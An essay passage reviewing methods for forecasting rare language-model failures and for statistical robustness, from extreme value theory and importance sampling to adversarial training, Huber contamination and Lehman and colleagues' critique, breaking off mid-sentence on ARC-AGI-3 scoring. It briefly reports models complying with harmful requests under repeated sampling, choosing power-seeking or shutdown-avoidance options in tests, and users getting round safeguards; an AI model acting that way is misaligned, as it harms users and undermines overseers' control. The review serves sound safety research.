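AI developers have a similar problem when they test a model on thousands of queries and then release it to people who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied extreme value theory to a small test with no failures to predict the worst queries in a large deployment.

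A test without failures still contains useful information because language models' outputs are partly random. A model may refuse a harmful request thousands of times and then comply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several models on 313 harmful queries. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer to each query, 1.6% of the queries produced a harmful answer. When it answered each query 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling, 74% produced at least one.

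Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the behaviour its elicitation probability, *p*. They convert it to a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

and assume that the highest scores have an exponential tail, which corresponds to a shape of 0 in the generalised Pareto formula. The logarithm of the share of queries above a given score then falls along a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

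Suppose, as an invented example, that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. As the number of queries grew tenfold, the exponent shrank in size by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each further tenfold increase, one query in 10,000 will exceed $10^{-2.67}$, or about 0.002, and one in 100,000 will exceed $10^{-1.78}$, or about 0.017. A developer could therefore expect to see the behaviour in a large deployment even though nobody saw it in the test.

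Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on four Claude models. They had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of all harmful answers, because this takes less computation.

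The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, compared with 2.4 for the simpler method. It was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so even a large miss was usually a small absolute difference.

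Jones and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, sampling full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looking for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten. In another test, they used system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to a model, and predicted how likely the model was to choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The average error was 0.05 in probability, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. However, the questions were multiple choice, and the answers may not reflect how the model acts elsewhere.

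Their deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would cost too much. They drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, and they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Fitting a line to ten points also makes the forecast sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest scores among 2,050 others. The forecast was too low by 1.8 powers of ten, even though the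 deployment was only about eight times as large as the test.

They distinguish three sources of error: chance, the shape of the tail, and rare kinds of input. Chance usually makes this forecast too high, so it can't explain eleven forecasts that were too low. The forecast will be too low if the true tail falls more slowly than an exponential curve. It will also be too low if a dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in deployment. For example, if one prompt in 100 million is dangerous, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100.

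A better forecasting formula can't solve this last problem if we can infer little about a model's scores on rare prompts from its scores on common ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore retrain the model so that its worst scores follow the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 and about 60. On the toxic prompts, the median reduction was 3.3-fold. Their training data included the rare kinds that the small tests lacked, so a developer must still find examples of them.

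### Making rare outputs easier to sample

Researchers who can run a system as often as they like can also estimate rare events by sampling rather than extrapolating. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that simple repeated sampling fails for very rare outputs because it takes too many attempts to find one. With importance sampling, researchers sample from a different distribution in which the event is more common, then correct for the difference.

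Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model would produce any harmful answer by altering its internal activity to create an unsafe version. If the unsafe version produces a particular harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, that answer gets a weight of one-thousandth. Averaging these weights gives the estimate for the original model. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

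Another approach divides a rare event into stages. Researchers can treat a one-in-a-million event as the last of six increasingly severe levels, each with a one-in-ten chance of following from the level before. They estimate each chance from a manageable number of samples, then multiply the estimates. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses this method to estimate the probability of faults such as endless repetition. In each of four comparisons with direct sampling, the average estimate fell within the direct method's 95% interval.

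Such checks are only possible for events common enough to sample directly, and estimates can be less accurate for rarer events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) compares several methods' estimates with known probabilities and finds that one method, which extrapolates from a model's internal activity, overestimates most for the rarest outputs.

In all these studies, researchers also need a rule for recognising the output, such as a keyword or a second model that judges harm. They can estimate the probability of an answer nobody has seen only if it belongs to a category somebody has described. Deliberately producing many severe failures can also be dangerous, which is why Schwarzer and Niekum chose to study extrapolation.

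### When the calculation may be wrong

A very small estimate may say less about the event than about the assumptions behind the estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

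A report that calculates a risk of one in a billion has estimated only $P(X \mid A)$. Suppose that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The total is

$$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6},$$

or about one in a million. Nearly all of the risk now comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the original calculation more precise would barely change the answer.

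One in a thousand is a modest estimate of the chance that a scientific argument has a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. They divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, because each can fail separately. If the theory and the calculations each have a 99.9% chance of being adequate and the model has a 99% chance, the whole argument has about a 98.8% chance. Even careful organisations make simple mistakes. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

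The formula also applies to the tail estimates above. If engineers are 90% sure the shape is 0, and think it would otherwise be 0.5, the chance of exceeding the threshold by 10 is 0.9 × 0.00005 + 0.1 × 0.028, or about 0.003. That is roughly 60 times the estimate from their preferred model.

Ord and colleagues agree that a mistake could generally make a reported risk too high as easily as too low, but when the reported risk is close to zero, the true figure can't be much lower. Adjusting for possible mistakes also matters little for ordinary risks, since an extra chance of one in a million barely changes a risk of 10%. It matters a great deal for claims like the one in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), where a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at a particle collider below $10^{-40}$, because no human argument is reliable enough to support a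 figure that low.

The weakest part of the formula is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is wrong. In the first example, changing it from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the total from one in a million to about two in a billion. There is usually no data for this number, because "the argument is wrong" is itself a catch-all for every mistake that nobody has noticed. So the formula is better for showing that a tiny estimate isn't trustworthy than for replacing it with an accurate one. A second, independent argument can reduce the problem, since both would have to be wrong at once.

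### The process has to stay the same

These estimates apply to the future only if future events come from the process that produced the data. An estimate of the missing mass based on one city's log may be good for that city but bad for one where people ride camels. A clean record is evidence only about the software that produced it, and a forecast based on last month's queries may fail once attackers find a new technique.

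An operator can check whether this condition held in the past. For example, the operator could estimate the missing mass from the first 5,000 events in the log, then count how many of the next 1,000 were of new kinds. An estimate of 2% would predict about 20, so if the count was 80, the process probably changed or the events were not independent. If the estimate and the count roughly agree, that is evidence that the process was stable during that period, but it doesn't guarantee that the process will be stable next year.

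Ord and colleagues' formula can include the chance that a process changes as one of the ways an argument might fail, but someone has to estimate that chance. The estimate usually comes from records of how often similar processes changed in the past, which help only if such processes keep changing at about the same rate.

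## How statistical robustness differs from readiness for the unforeseen

When engineers expect the process that produced their data to change, they can use robust methods, which give guarantees for a range of conditions instead of one. But they choose that range beforehand, so the guarantee covers an unforeseen event only if the event falls inside the range.

### The worst distribution in a set

Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss under one distribution. Distributionally robust optimisation looks for the model with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set $\mathcal{A}$:

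$$\min_{h} \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim Q}\left[\ell(h(x), y)\right]$$

Here *h* is the model, ℓ is the loss, and "sup" is the highest expected loss that the distributions *Q* in the set reach or approach. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the theory partly to the maxmin rule, which has the same worst-case form.

Designers often build the set as a "ball" that contains every distribution within a chosen radius of the training data. How they measure distance affects which distributions the ball contains.

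Suppose a car's software allows for three states of the road: dry, covered by 10 cm of water, and flooded to 60 cm. In the training data (the figures are invented), 90% of recordings show a dry road, 10% show 10 cm of water and none show a flood. Driving on has a loss of 1,000 in a flood and 0 otherwise, while stopping has a loss of 5 in every state. Driving on has an expected loss of 0 based on the training data alone, so the car drives on.

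One common measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With $\hat{P}$ for the training data and *s* for the state of the road, it is

$$KL(Q \,\|\, \hat{P}) = \sum_s Q(s) \ln \frac{Q(s)}{\hat{P}(s)}.$$

Raising the share of roads under 10 cm of water from 10% to 30% gives a divergence of about 0.15, so a ball of radius 0.2 includes that change. For the flood, $\hat{P}(s)$ is zero. If *Q* assigns floods a probability of even one in a billion, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. No ball of finite radius includes such a *Q*, so the worst expected loss of driving on stays at 0.

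Kuhn and colleagues also describe a set based on the divergence with the two distributions in the opposite order, $KL(\hat{P} \,\|\, Q)$, which makes the flood's term zero instead of infinite. With a radius of *r*, this set includes distributions that give floods a probability of up to $1 - e^{-r}$, or about 1% for a radius of 0.01.

The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, which Kuhn and colleagues compare to reshaping a pile of sand. In the simplest version, the work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. If the designers measure the distance between two states by their difference in water depth, the flood is 50 cm from the nearest recorded state. With a radius of 0.1 cm, floods can therefore have a probability of at most 0.1/50, or 0.2%.

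| Ambiguity set | Highest probability of a flood | Worst expected loss of driving on |
|---|---|---|
| KL ball, any finite radius | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed KL ball, radius 0.01 | About 1% | About 10 |
| Wasserstein ball, radius 0.1 cm | 0.2% | 2 |
| Wasserstein ball, radius 0.5 cm | 1% | 10 |

With a Wasserstein ball, the car stops only if the radius is above 0.25 cm, so when designers choose the radius, they also choose how common floods may be. A stricter version of the distance limits how far any probability can move, and with that version a radius of 20 cm excludes the flood completely.

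*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) proves a bound on the model's excess loss that holds for any new distribution inside the ball but does not apply to distributions outside it. The excess loss is at most a local worst-case figure plus four times the product of the ball's radius and the loss function's steepest slope.

A Wasserstein ball can still cover situations that nobody has thought about individually. *Data-Driven Two-Stage Conic Optimization with Zero-One Uncertainties* (Subramanyam, El Tonbari and Kim, 2020) studies networks, such as power grids, whose parts either work or fail. A network with 50 such parts has 2<sup>50</sup> possible states, about a quadrillion. No engineer has considered each one, but for every state, a Wasserstein ball of any positive radius includes distributions that give that state some probability.

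One example is a small supply network in which three nodes can fail. Planning from observed frequencies took at least 1,000 samples to come within 5% of the best possible cost, and the Wasserstein plan did much better with few samples. But with a distance that treats all different states as equally far apart, the robust plan did no better than the plan based on observed frequencies. The only unobserved state that could then gain probability was the worst one, the failure of the whole network.

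The list must also include the right kinds of states. A list that only classifies parts as working or failed cannot represent a gas compressor that keeps running but delivers the wrong pressure, whatever the radius.

### Small changes to every image

Adversarial training protects an image classifier against small changes made to cause errors. For each training image, an algorithm searches nearby images for one that raises the loss as much as possible, then trains the classifier on it. The designers have to define "nearby", usually with a norm ball. In the most common kind, the L-infinity ball, a radius of 8/255 means that every colour value may change by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The designers also assume that every image in the ball has the same correct label as the original.

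Even this narrow task is difficult. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Robust classifiers labelled 82–94% of the unaltered photographs correctly, but only 27–64% when an attack could alter them within a radius of 8/255. A reference model without this protection scored 99.44% on unaltered photographs. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports higher accuracy under attack, 70.69%, for the best of ten classifiers from a public leaderboard, possibly because it tested different classifiers.

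An attack that fails to find a harmful change doesn't prove that none exists. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) therefore also reports certified accuracy, which counts an image only if a verifier proves that the classifier is robust to every change up to a fixed size. The proof doesn't cover images that differ by more than that.

Robust accuracy falls quickly as the ball of allowed perturbations grows. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a standard training method achieved 46.95% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, where random guessing among the ten categories would score 10%.

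A classifier that is robust to one kind of change to its input may not be robust to another. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, describes a classifier of handwritten digits that researchers considered highly robust within an L-infinity ball, which limits the change to each pixel. Attackers broke it by using an L1 ball, which limits the total change to an image. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested classifiers against attacks not used in training and found "little robustness". Those results concern older defences, but *Auto-ART* still recommends testing with several norms because testing with only one can miss failures.

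A flood would be outside all these balls because water covering the road changes a large part of the picture by much more than 8 steps. The flood also changes the correct response, which the method assumes stays the same.

### Named groups and varied simulations

An average can hide poor performance in a minority of cases. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 11% at night. If 90% of the recordings are from daytime, it misses 2% on average. A second detector misses 3% both by day and at night. Ordinary training selects the first detector because its average is lower, although it is much worse at night.

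Group robustness prefers the other detector, because it minimises the loss in the worst group:

$$\min_h \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_g}\left[\ell(h(x), y)\right],$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of cases in group *g*. This is distributionally robust optimisation with an ambiguity set that contains every mixture of the groups. The guarantee therefore survives even if the car starts driving only at night.

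The designers have to name the groups and collect examples of each. If they have groups for day and night but none for snow, the method gives no assurance about snow. A group can also be too broad. If one in 1,000 recordings in a "rain" group shows a flood, the group's average hides poor performance in floods, just as the overall average hid poor performance at night.

Engineers can also apply the worst-case approach to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, often in a simulator. Some robust versions choose the policy with the best worst-case performance across a set of possible transition probabilities. Others train one policy in many simulated worlds, randomly changing properties such as tyre grip, vehicle weight and sensor delay. In both cases the designers decide what can vary and by how much.

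Varying the conditions in a simulator can prepare a car for problems whose causes its designers never considered. If the simulator includes very low grip, the car may cope with grain spilled from a lorry, because the tyres behave much as they would on ice. But if the simulated engine can't take in water, the car won't learn that a flood can stall it, however much the grip varies. The AI researcher Joel Lehman and his colleagues criticise reinforcement learning more generally for neglecting unknown futures.

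### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible outcomes instead of a single forecast, and its guarantee requires few assumptions. The designers keep, say, 999 recordings out of training. They score each one by how badly the model's prediction fitted what happened, then sort the scores from lowest to highest. The 950th score becomes the threshold. In a new situation, the car's prediction set contains every outcome whose score would be no higher than that threshold.

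Suppose the new case and the 999 recordings are exchangeable, which means every order of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It has at least a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950, so the prediction set has at least a 95% chance of containing the true outcome. This holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model tends to produce large sets.

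*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) points out two limits on this guarantee. It depends on exchangeability, which fails if the car moves to a city where people drive differently. It is also "marginal", meaning it holds on average over all cases. If floods make up 1% of cases, the car could be wrong in every flood and still reach 95% overall.

The prediction set can contain only listed outcomes. When a lorry hauls a house into the junction, even the most cautious set the car can produce includes only the other car stopping, stopping late or driving through.

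### Huber's arbitrary contamination

One classical model seems to escape these limits. In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed treating data as a mixture,

$$(1 - \varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q,$$

where *P* is the clean distribution, ε is the share of contamination and *Q* can be any distribution at all. *Q* could include a house on a lorry, a broken camera, or something nobody has a name for. Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, class such models among the "imprecise probabilities", which include the sets of probabilities used for Ellsberg's urn.

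Under Huber's model, an estimate of *P* can be guaranteed to stay accurate. Suppose engineers want to estimate the typical speed of approaching cars, but 5% of the recordings are contaminated. The average could be wrong by any amount, because a single bad reading can be arbitrarily large. But with enough data, the median must lie between about the 47th and 53rd percentiles of the clean speeds, whatever the contamination contains. According to *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025), researchers now know the best achievable error rates, exactly or nearly, for many basic estimation tasks of this kind.

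The median is stable because unusual readings have very little influence on it. If one of the contaminated recordings shows a house, the engineers still get a good estimate of ordinary speeds, but the car learns nothing about houses. Robust statistics limits the influence of such recordings, even though they may be the ones a driverless car most needs to learn from.

The guarantee depends on the share of contamination. With 20% contamination instead of 5%, the median could lie anywhere from the 37.5th to the 62.5th percentile. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that consistent estimation is impossible while the share stays constant, so more data won't fix this. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) adds that valid inference depends on both ε and *Q*, and that people often calculate as if there were no contamination.

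Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, work out what it costs not to know ε when the clean data follow a bell curve. An algorithm can estimate the centre of the curve almost as well without knowing ε. The difficulty is saying how accurate the estimate is. For *n* measurements of a single quantity, the width of the best confidence interval is roughly proportional to

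$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \varepsilon \;\text{ if ε is known, and }\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{\ln n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}} \;\text{ if it is not.}$$

Suppose the data are clean, so ε is 0. Engineers who know this can halve the width of their interval by going from one million measurements to four million, but those who don't would need about 10<sup>24</sup> measurements because their interval has to allow for possible contamination. Even this result assumes that ε is no higher than a known limit, which Diakonikolas and colleagues set at 5%.

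**The guarantee also needs a limit on the loss.** So far the contamination was in the training data. If it can also occur on the road, the worst expected loss of an action, as Chen and colleagues show, is

$$(1 - \varepsilon) \times \text{(mean loss)} + \varepsilon \times \text{(highest possible loss)}.$$

This has the same form as the "something else" calculation for the junction, with the highest possible losses in place of guessed ones. If the losses have no upper limit, the totals for going and waiting are both infinite, and the car has no basis for choosing.

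To use the formula properly, the designers need limits that hold for events they have not thought of. Their existing list gives limits of 1,000 for going and 5 for waiting. With ε at 1% and mean losses of 2 and 5, the totals are 11.98 and 5, so the car waits. But the limit of 5 assumes that nothing worse than a short delay can happen to a waiting car, which is false if a runaway trailer is rolling towards it.

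Chen and colleagues avoid infinite losses by finding a "bulk" region that probably contains most of the clean distribution. They allow arbitrary contamination only inside this region, and control the losses outside it by assuming a limit on certain averages. The method did well in tests on stock control, house prices in different areas and online comments from a different demographic mix. However, the bulk can't contain everything, and a house on a lorry would probably be outside it. With 10,000 recordings for choosing the region, the most their formula can certify at 95% confidence is that the bulk holds about 98.6% of the clean probability.

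### When somebody chooses the input

In ordinary driving, a rare weakness causes few failures. Suppose one camera image in 100 million makes a car mistake a red light for a green one. A fleet that processes a billion images would make the mistake about ten times.

An attacker can make a rare mistake happen far more often. If someone finds a pattern that triggers the mistake, prints the pattern on a sticker and puts it beside a busy traffic light, every car that passes could fail. The number of failures then depends on how many stickers the attacker puts up and how long they stay there, not on how rare the pattern was in the training data.

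Rarity makes the weakness harder to find, but computers can search quickly. Someone with a copy of the software who tried 1,000 random images a second would need about 28 hours on average to find an image that occurs once in 100 million. Guided searches can be much faster. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) explains that an attacker who knows everything about a classifier can calculate which changes will mislead it. An attacker who knows less can train a substitute on similar data, develop an attack against the substitute, and then try it on the original.

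This problem has already occurred in spam filtering. Early filters read the text of emails. Biggio and Roli report that in 2005 spammers began putting their messages inside pictures, which those filters could not read. Earlier mail had lacked picture spam, yet spammers sent large amounts of it in 2006 and 2007. Developers responded with software that recognised known spam pictures or extracted text from pictures. Spammers then added random noise to the pictures, and developers had to respond again.

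Biggio and Roli conclude that reacting to past attacks can't prevent new kinds. They recommend that designers simulate attacks before releasing a system, starting from a description of the attacker's goal, knowledge and ability to change the input. This is good advice, but the description may be incomplete. For example, a designer who assumed that spammers could change only the wording of a message would have missed spam that put its text in pictures.

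Norm balls are descriptions of this kind, and real attackers don't have to stay within them. Goodfellow gives the example of a 2017 study in which Eykholt and colleagues made a classifier misread a stop sign by putting stickers on it. The stickers changed a few areas of the sign by a lot, whereas an L-infinity ball allows only small changes to each pixel.

Huber's formula can also describe attacks, with ε as the share of inputs the attacker controls. That share may be tiny across a whole fleet, but it is close to 1 at the traffic light with the sticker, so the mean loss in normal traffic hardly matters there. The attacker's access, money and motive limit the damage. Far more people could put up a sticker than arrange for a house to block a junction.

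### What a robustness guarantee covers

For the methods that limit expected loss, the guarantee has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim Q}\left[L(a, s)\right] \leq B \quad \text{for every } Q \text{ in } \mathcal{A},$$

where *a* is the car's action or policy, *s* is an outcome in the sample space, *L* is the loss and *B* is the limit. It tells the designers something about a real road only if

- the sample space has a place for what happens there,
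- *L* gives roughly the right loss for it, and
- the true distribution is in $\mathcal{A}$.

Robustness means the loss stays acceptable while the distribution varies within $\mathcal{A}$. Readiness for the unforeseen means the results stay acceptable when something the designers did not anticipate causes at least one of these conditions to fail.

A car may move to a city where drivers run red lights 20 times as often. If its designers allowed for that rate, the car needs only robustness, because the other two conditions still hold.

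If a lorry carrying a house stops in the junction, statistical robustness is not enough, because the sample space does not include the house. The car may still stop safely, for example because it brakes for any large object, but the inequality does not imply that it will.

A flood can be a borderline case. Suppose designers thinking only of puddles measured water depth on a scale from 0 to 100 cm. A flood 60 cm deep is then in the sample space, although nobody thought of floods, and a Wasserstein ball can include a distribution that gives it a probability of 1%. But if the designers set the loss at 0.1 per centimetre, to allow for spray and reduced grip, the flood has a loss of only 6. It adds 0.06 to the expected loss of driving on, whereas the true loss of 1,000 would add 10, and the car drives into the water. If the designers had instead made the loss rise sharply once water could reach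 the engine's air intake, the same ball would have protected the car from the flood.

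## Whether more data and more general models remove the problem

The car that drove into the flood might have stopped if its training recordings had included floods. Engineers could add recordings from more places and kinds of weather, and train a larger, more general model on them. The cases still missing might then be too few to matter.

In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) doubt that more data and more general models are enough to remove the problem. They mainly criticize reinforcement learning, but they think most of their argument applies to machine learning in general.

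### The argument against relying on more training

Lehman and colleagues' case comes down to these claims:

1. Reinforcement learning assumes that a system will work in the same world it trained in.
2. Meta-learning, or "learning how to learn", only moves that assumption from one task to a distribution of tasks.
3. Training hard on the cases designers anticipate can make a system more fragile in other cases.
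4. The real world keeps producing cases that nobody anticipated.

If all four are true, more training of the same kind won't reliably prepare a system for unforeseen situations, and it could do harm.

The standard objective in reinforcement learning shows how a training method can leave things out. The system tries to maximise

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots,$$

where the *R*s are rewards at successive steps and the discount factor γ is below 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps later has a weight of only $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds, so training would almost ignore a disaster that came two minutes after its cause. Designers can raise γ, but this can make learning slower and noisier.

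In meta-learning, a system practises on many related tasks so that it can adapt to another one. Lehman and colleagues point out that the system's best strategy is to work out which familiar kind of task it faces and use the solution it has already learned. A car trained on the traffic rules of 50 cities may learn to recognise within minutes which set of rules applies, but its training doesn't reward it for working out a rule unlike any in those cities.

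The third claim is that training only on ordinary situations removes margins of safety. An aircraft that carries only enough fuel to reach its destination does slightly better on ordinary flights, so a training process that includes only those flights will remove extra fuel that could prevent a catastrophe when something unexpected happens. Lehman and colleagues support this claim with examples like this one, not experiments. It holds for some kinds of training, but more training can also improve performance in cases nobody anticipated.

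Lehman and colleagues' best-known example is an agent that learns to separate edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of their caps. The agent then finds an unfamiliar species whose features resemble those of edible ones. A neural network may classify the species as edible because it generalises from the nearest examples. They say the agent should leave the mushroom alone, because the species is new and a mistake could be fatal.

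Minimizing expected loss can lead to the same choice if the probabilities are right. If dying is 10,000 times as bad as missing a meal, the agent should eat only when the chance of poison is below 1 in 10,000. But the network may give an even lower probability for the new species because its training data included no deadly mushroom with similar features. More examples of known species could make the network more confident without adding any information about the new one.

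### Evolution as a comparison

Lehman and colleagues call the usual approach "anticipate-and-train". Engineers collect many problems, add others they think might arise, train one policy on all of them, and release it into a changing world. Lehman and colleagues contrast this with "diversify-and-filter", in which many different solutions face problems as they arise, and those that fail disappear. They think evolution, science and market competition largely work this way.

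Zebra mussels are one of their examples. In the late 1980s these mussels travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks. They had not evolved in the lakes, but they spread rapidly there and clogged water pipes.

However, species that made similar journeys and died left little evidence. If 1,000 species arrived in new waters and each had a 1% chance of thriving, about ten would thrive. Someone who studied only those ten would greatly overestimate how well species cope with unfamiliar surroundings.

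Lehman and colleagues' account includes failure, since filtering removes lineages that cannot cope. They claim that this makes evolution as a whole robust and tends to favour robust organisms. But a lineage's long survival is evidence only that it could cope with the challenges it faced. Trilobites flourished for over 200 million years before they declined, partly because of better-adapted predators such as early jawed fish.

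The method is also hard to copy on a public road. A company could release 1,000 different driving policies and keep the ones that didn't crash, but the crashes would be unacceptable. It could filter the policies in a simulator instead, but that would test them only on events the simulator can produce.

The conclusion also depends on what evolution is compared with. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) draws an analogy between evolutionary theory and machine learning, but warns against matching organisms, populations and genotypes one to one with parts of a learning system. If a trained driving model is like a single organism, it may be no more fragile than most organisms in an unfamiliar habitat. Life as a whole is better compared with the car industry, which also tries many designs and drops the failures.

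*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) recommends using two approaches together: optimisation for well-defined problems, and an open-ended search for novelty to supply new solutions and objectives.

### Whether any algorithm could do it

The theorists Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman make the stronger claim that algorithms cannot deal with open-ended novelty at all. Their claim builds on Kauffman's argument that nobody can list every use of a thing in advance. If an algorithm can work only with possibilities that somebody has specified, it can't find the others, though organisms do. Jaeger's *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) similarly concludes in its subtitle that artificial "agents" are not proper agents and won't be.

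One reply is that a program can find a new use without a list of uses, by trying things and keeping what works. For example, engineers discovered that a tractor's engine block could serve as its chassis. A program that varied tractor designs at random and tested their strength in a simulator might find the same solution, even if nobody had listed "chassis" as a use for an engine block. The simulator would have to include the block's rigidity, but nobody would have to notice beforehand why rigidity mattered.

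Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could answer that the programmers still chose the simulator and the test of success. This seriously limits many present systems. But to show that it limits every possible algorithm, they would also have to show that no algorithm could imitate what a brain does when it finds a new use for something.

Lehman and colleagues make a weaker claim, about current methods. They say they are not sceptics of algorithmic intelligence, and that nothing in principle prevents machine learning from using diversify-and-filter. Results from newer systems can therefore count for or against their claim.

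### The case for scale

Broad training data can include many outcomes that a car's designers never thought of, because other people have filmed them or written about them. For example, if a model is trained on millions of videos and a large part of the internet, its data may include several houses being carried on lorries.

A general model can also adapt to a new task without retraining by using instructions or examples in its input. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, a car's software might read a temporary sign about a house move and then follow the crew's signals, even if no training example combined the two.

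Lehman and colleagues accept that large models have surprising and powerful abilities, and that their failures are "a moving target". They suggest that much of the success comes from interpolation in a highly abstract space, where even a request with new wording lies between familiar ones. They doubt that this extends to new kinds of events. As evidence, they cite users who find new ways around models' safeguards, and self-driving cars confused by traffic lights on the back of a trailer. But they were writing in January 2025, and later results are relevant to two of their examples.

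### Driving in another country

Lehman and colleagues wrote that training a driving policy only in the United States and using it in Britain without further training seemed "exceedingly ambitious". Wayve, a London company, tried going from Britain to the United States, which also means changing sides of the road.

According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, Wayve's model lagged when it first drove in the United States without American training. It improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of American driving, and a further 400 hours brought a 40-fold improvement. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Wayve collected the 500 hours over eight weeks and that performance was then approaching the British level, though all these figures come from Wayve.

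Transfer without local training did fall short, as Lehman and colleagues expected, but surprisingly little local data closed most of the gap. Wayve also found that training on British, American and German data together improved performance in all three countries more than training on local data alone. Preparing for one country's roads therefore helped on another's, which counts against reading Lehman and colleagues' third claim as a general rule.

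The 500 hours can't have taught the model much about rare American events. At an average of 25 miles per hour, they cover 12,500 miles. An event that happens once every million miles would have about a 1% chance of appearing. For nearly all such events, the model would have to rely on what it had learned elsewhere.

Wayve has since reported much wider transfer. In June 2025, it said it had taken one model to 90 cities in 90 days without retraining (Wayve, 2025). In 2026, the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Wayve investor, put the total at more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan. The pension plan describes this driving as "zero-shot", meaning that Wayve did not fine-tune the model for each city first. But the training data came from over 70 countries, so a city could be new to the model while its country's signs and rules were familiar.

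This is good evidence that broad data makes new places more familiar. It doesn't test the case Lehman and colleagues described, in which all the training data comes from one country. A count of cities also isn't evidence of how a car would respond to a house in the junction.

### ARC-AGI-3

Lehman and colleagues also cited an earlier set of puzzles from the ARC Prize, a project that tests how well AI systems learn new tasks. They argued that a new kind of task with few similar examples in the training data is an unknown unknown for the model. The project's newest test consists of games without instructions, so it is closer to the problem of unknown unknowns.

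The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, of which 25 are public. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys or click a cell. Players must work out the rules and the goal by acting. The games avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols, and rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

The designers judged two games to be probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also tested the candidate games on 486 members of the public. Ten people tried each game, and the designers accepted it only if at least two of them completed it on their first encounter. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes.

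Scores depend on how many actions a system takes. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system needs *a*, the level scores about

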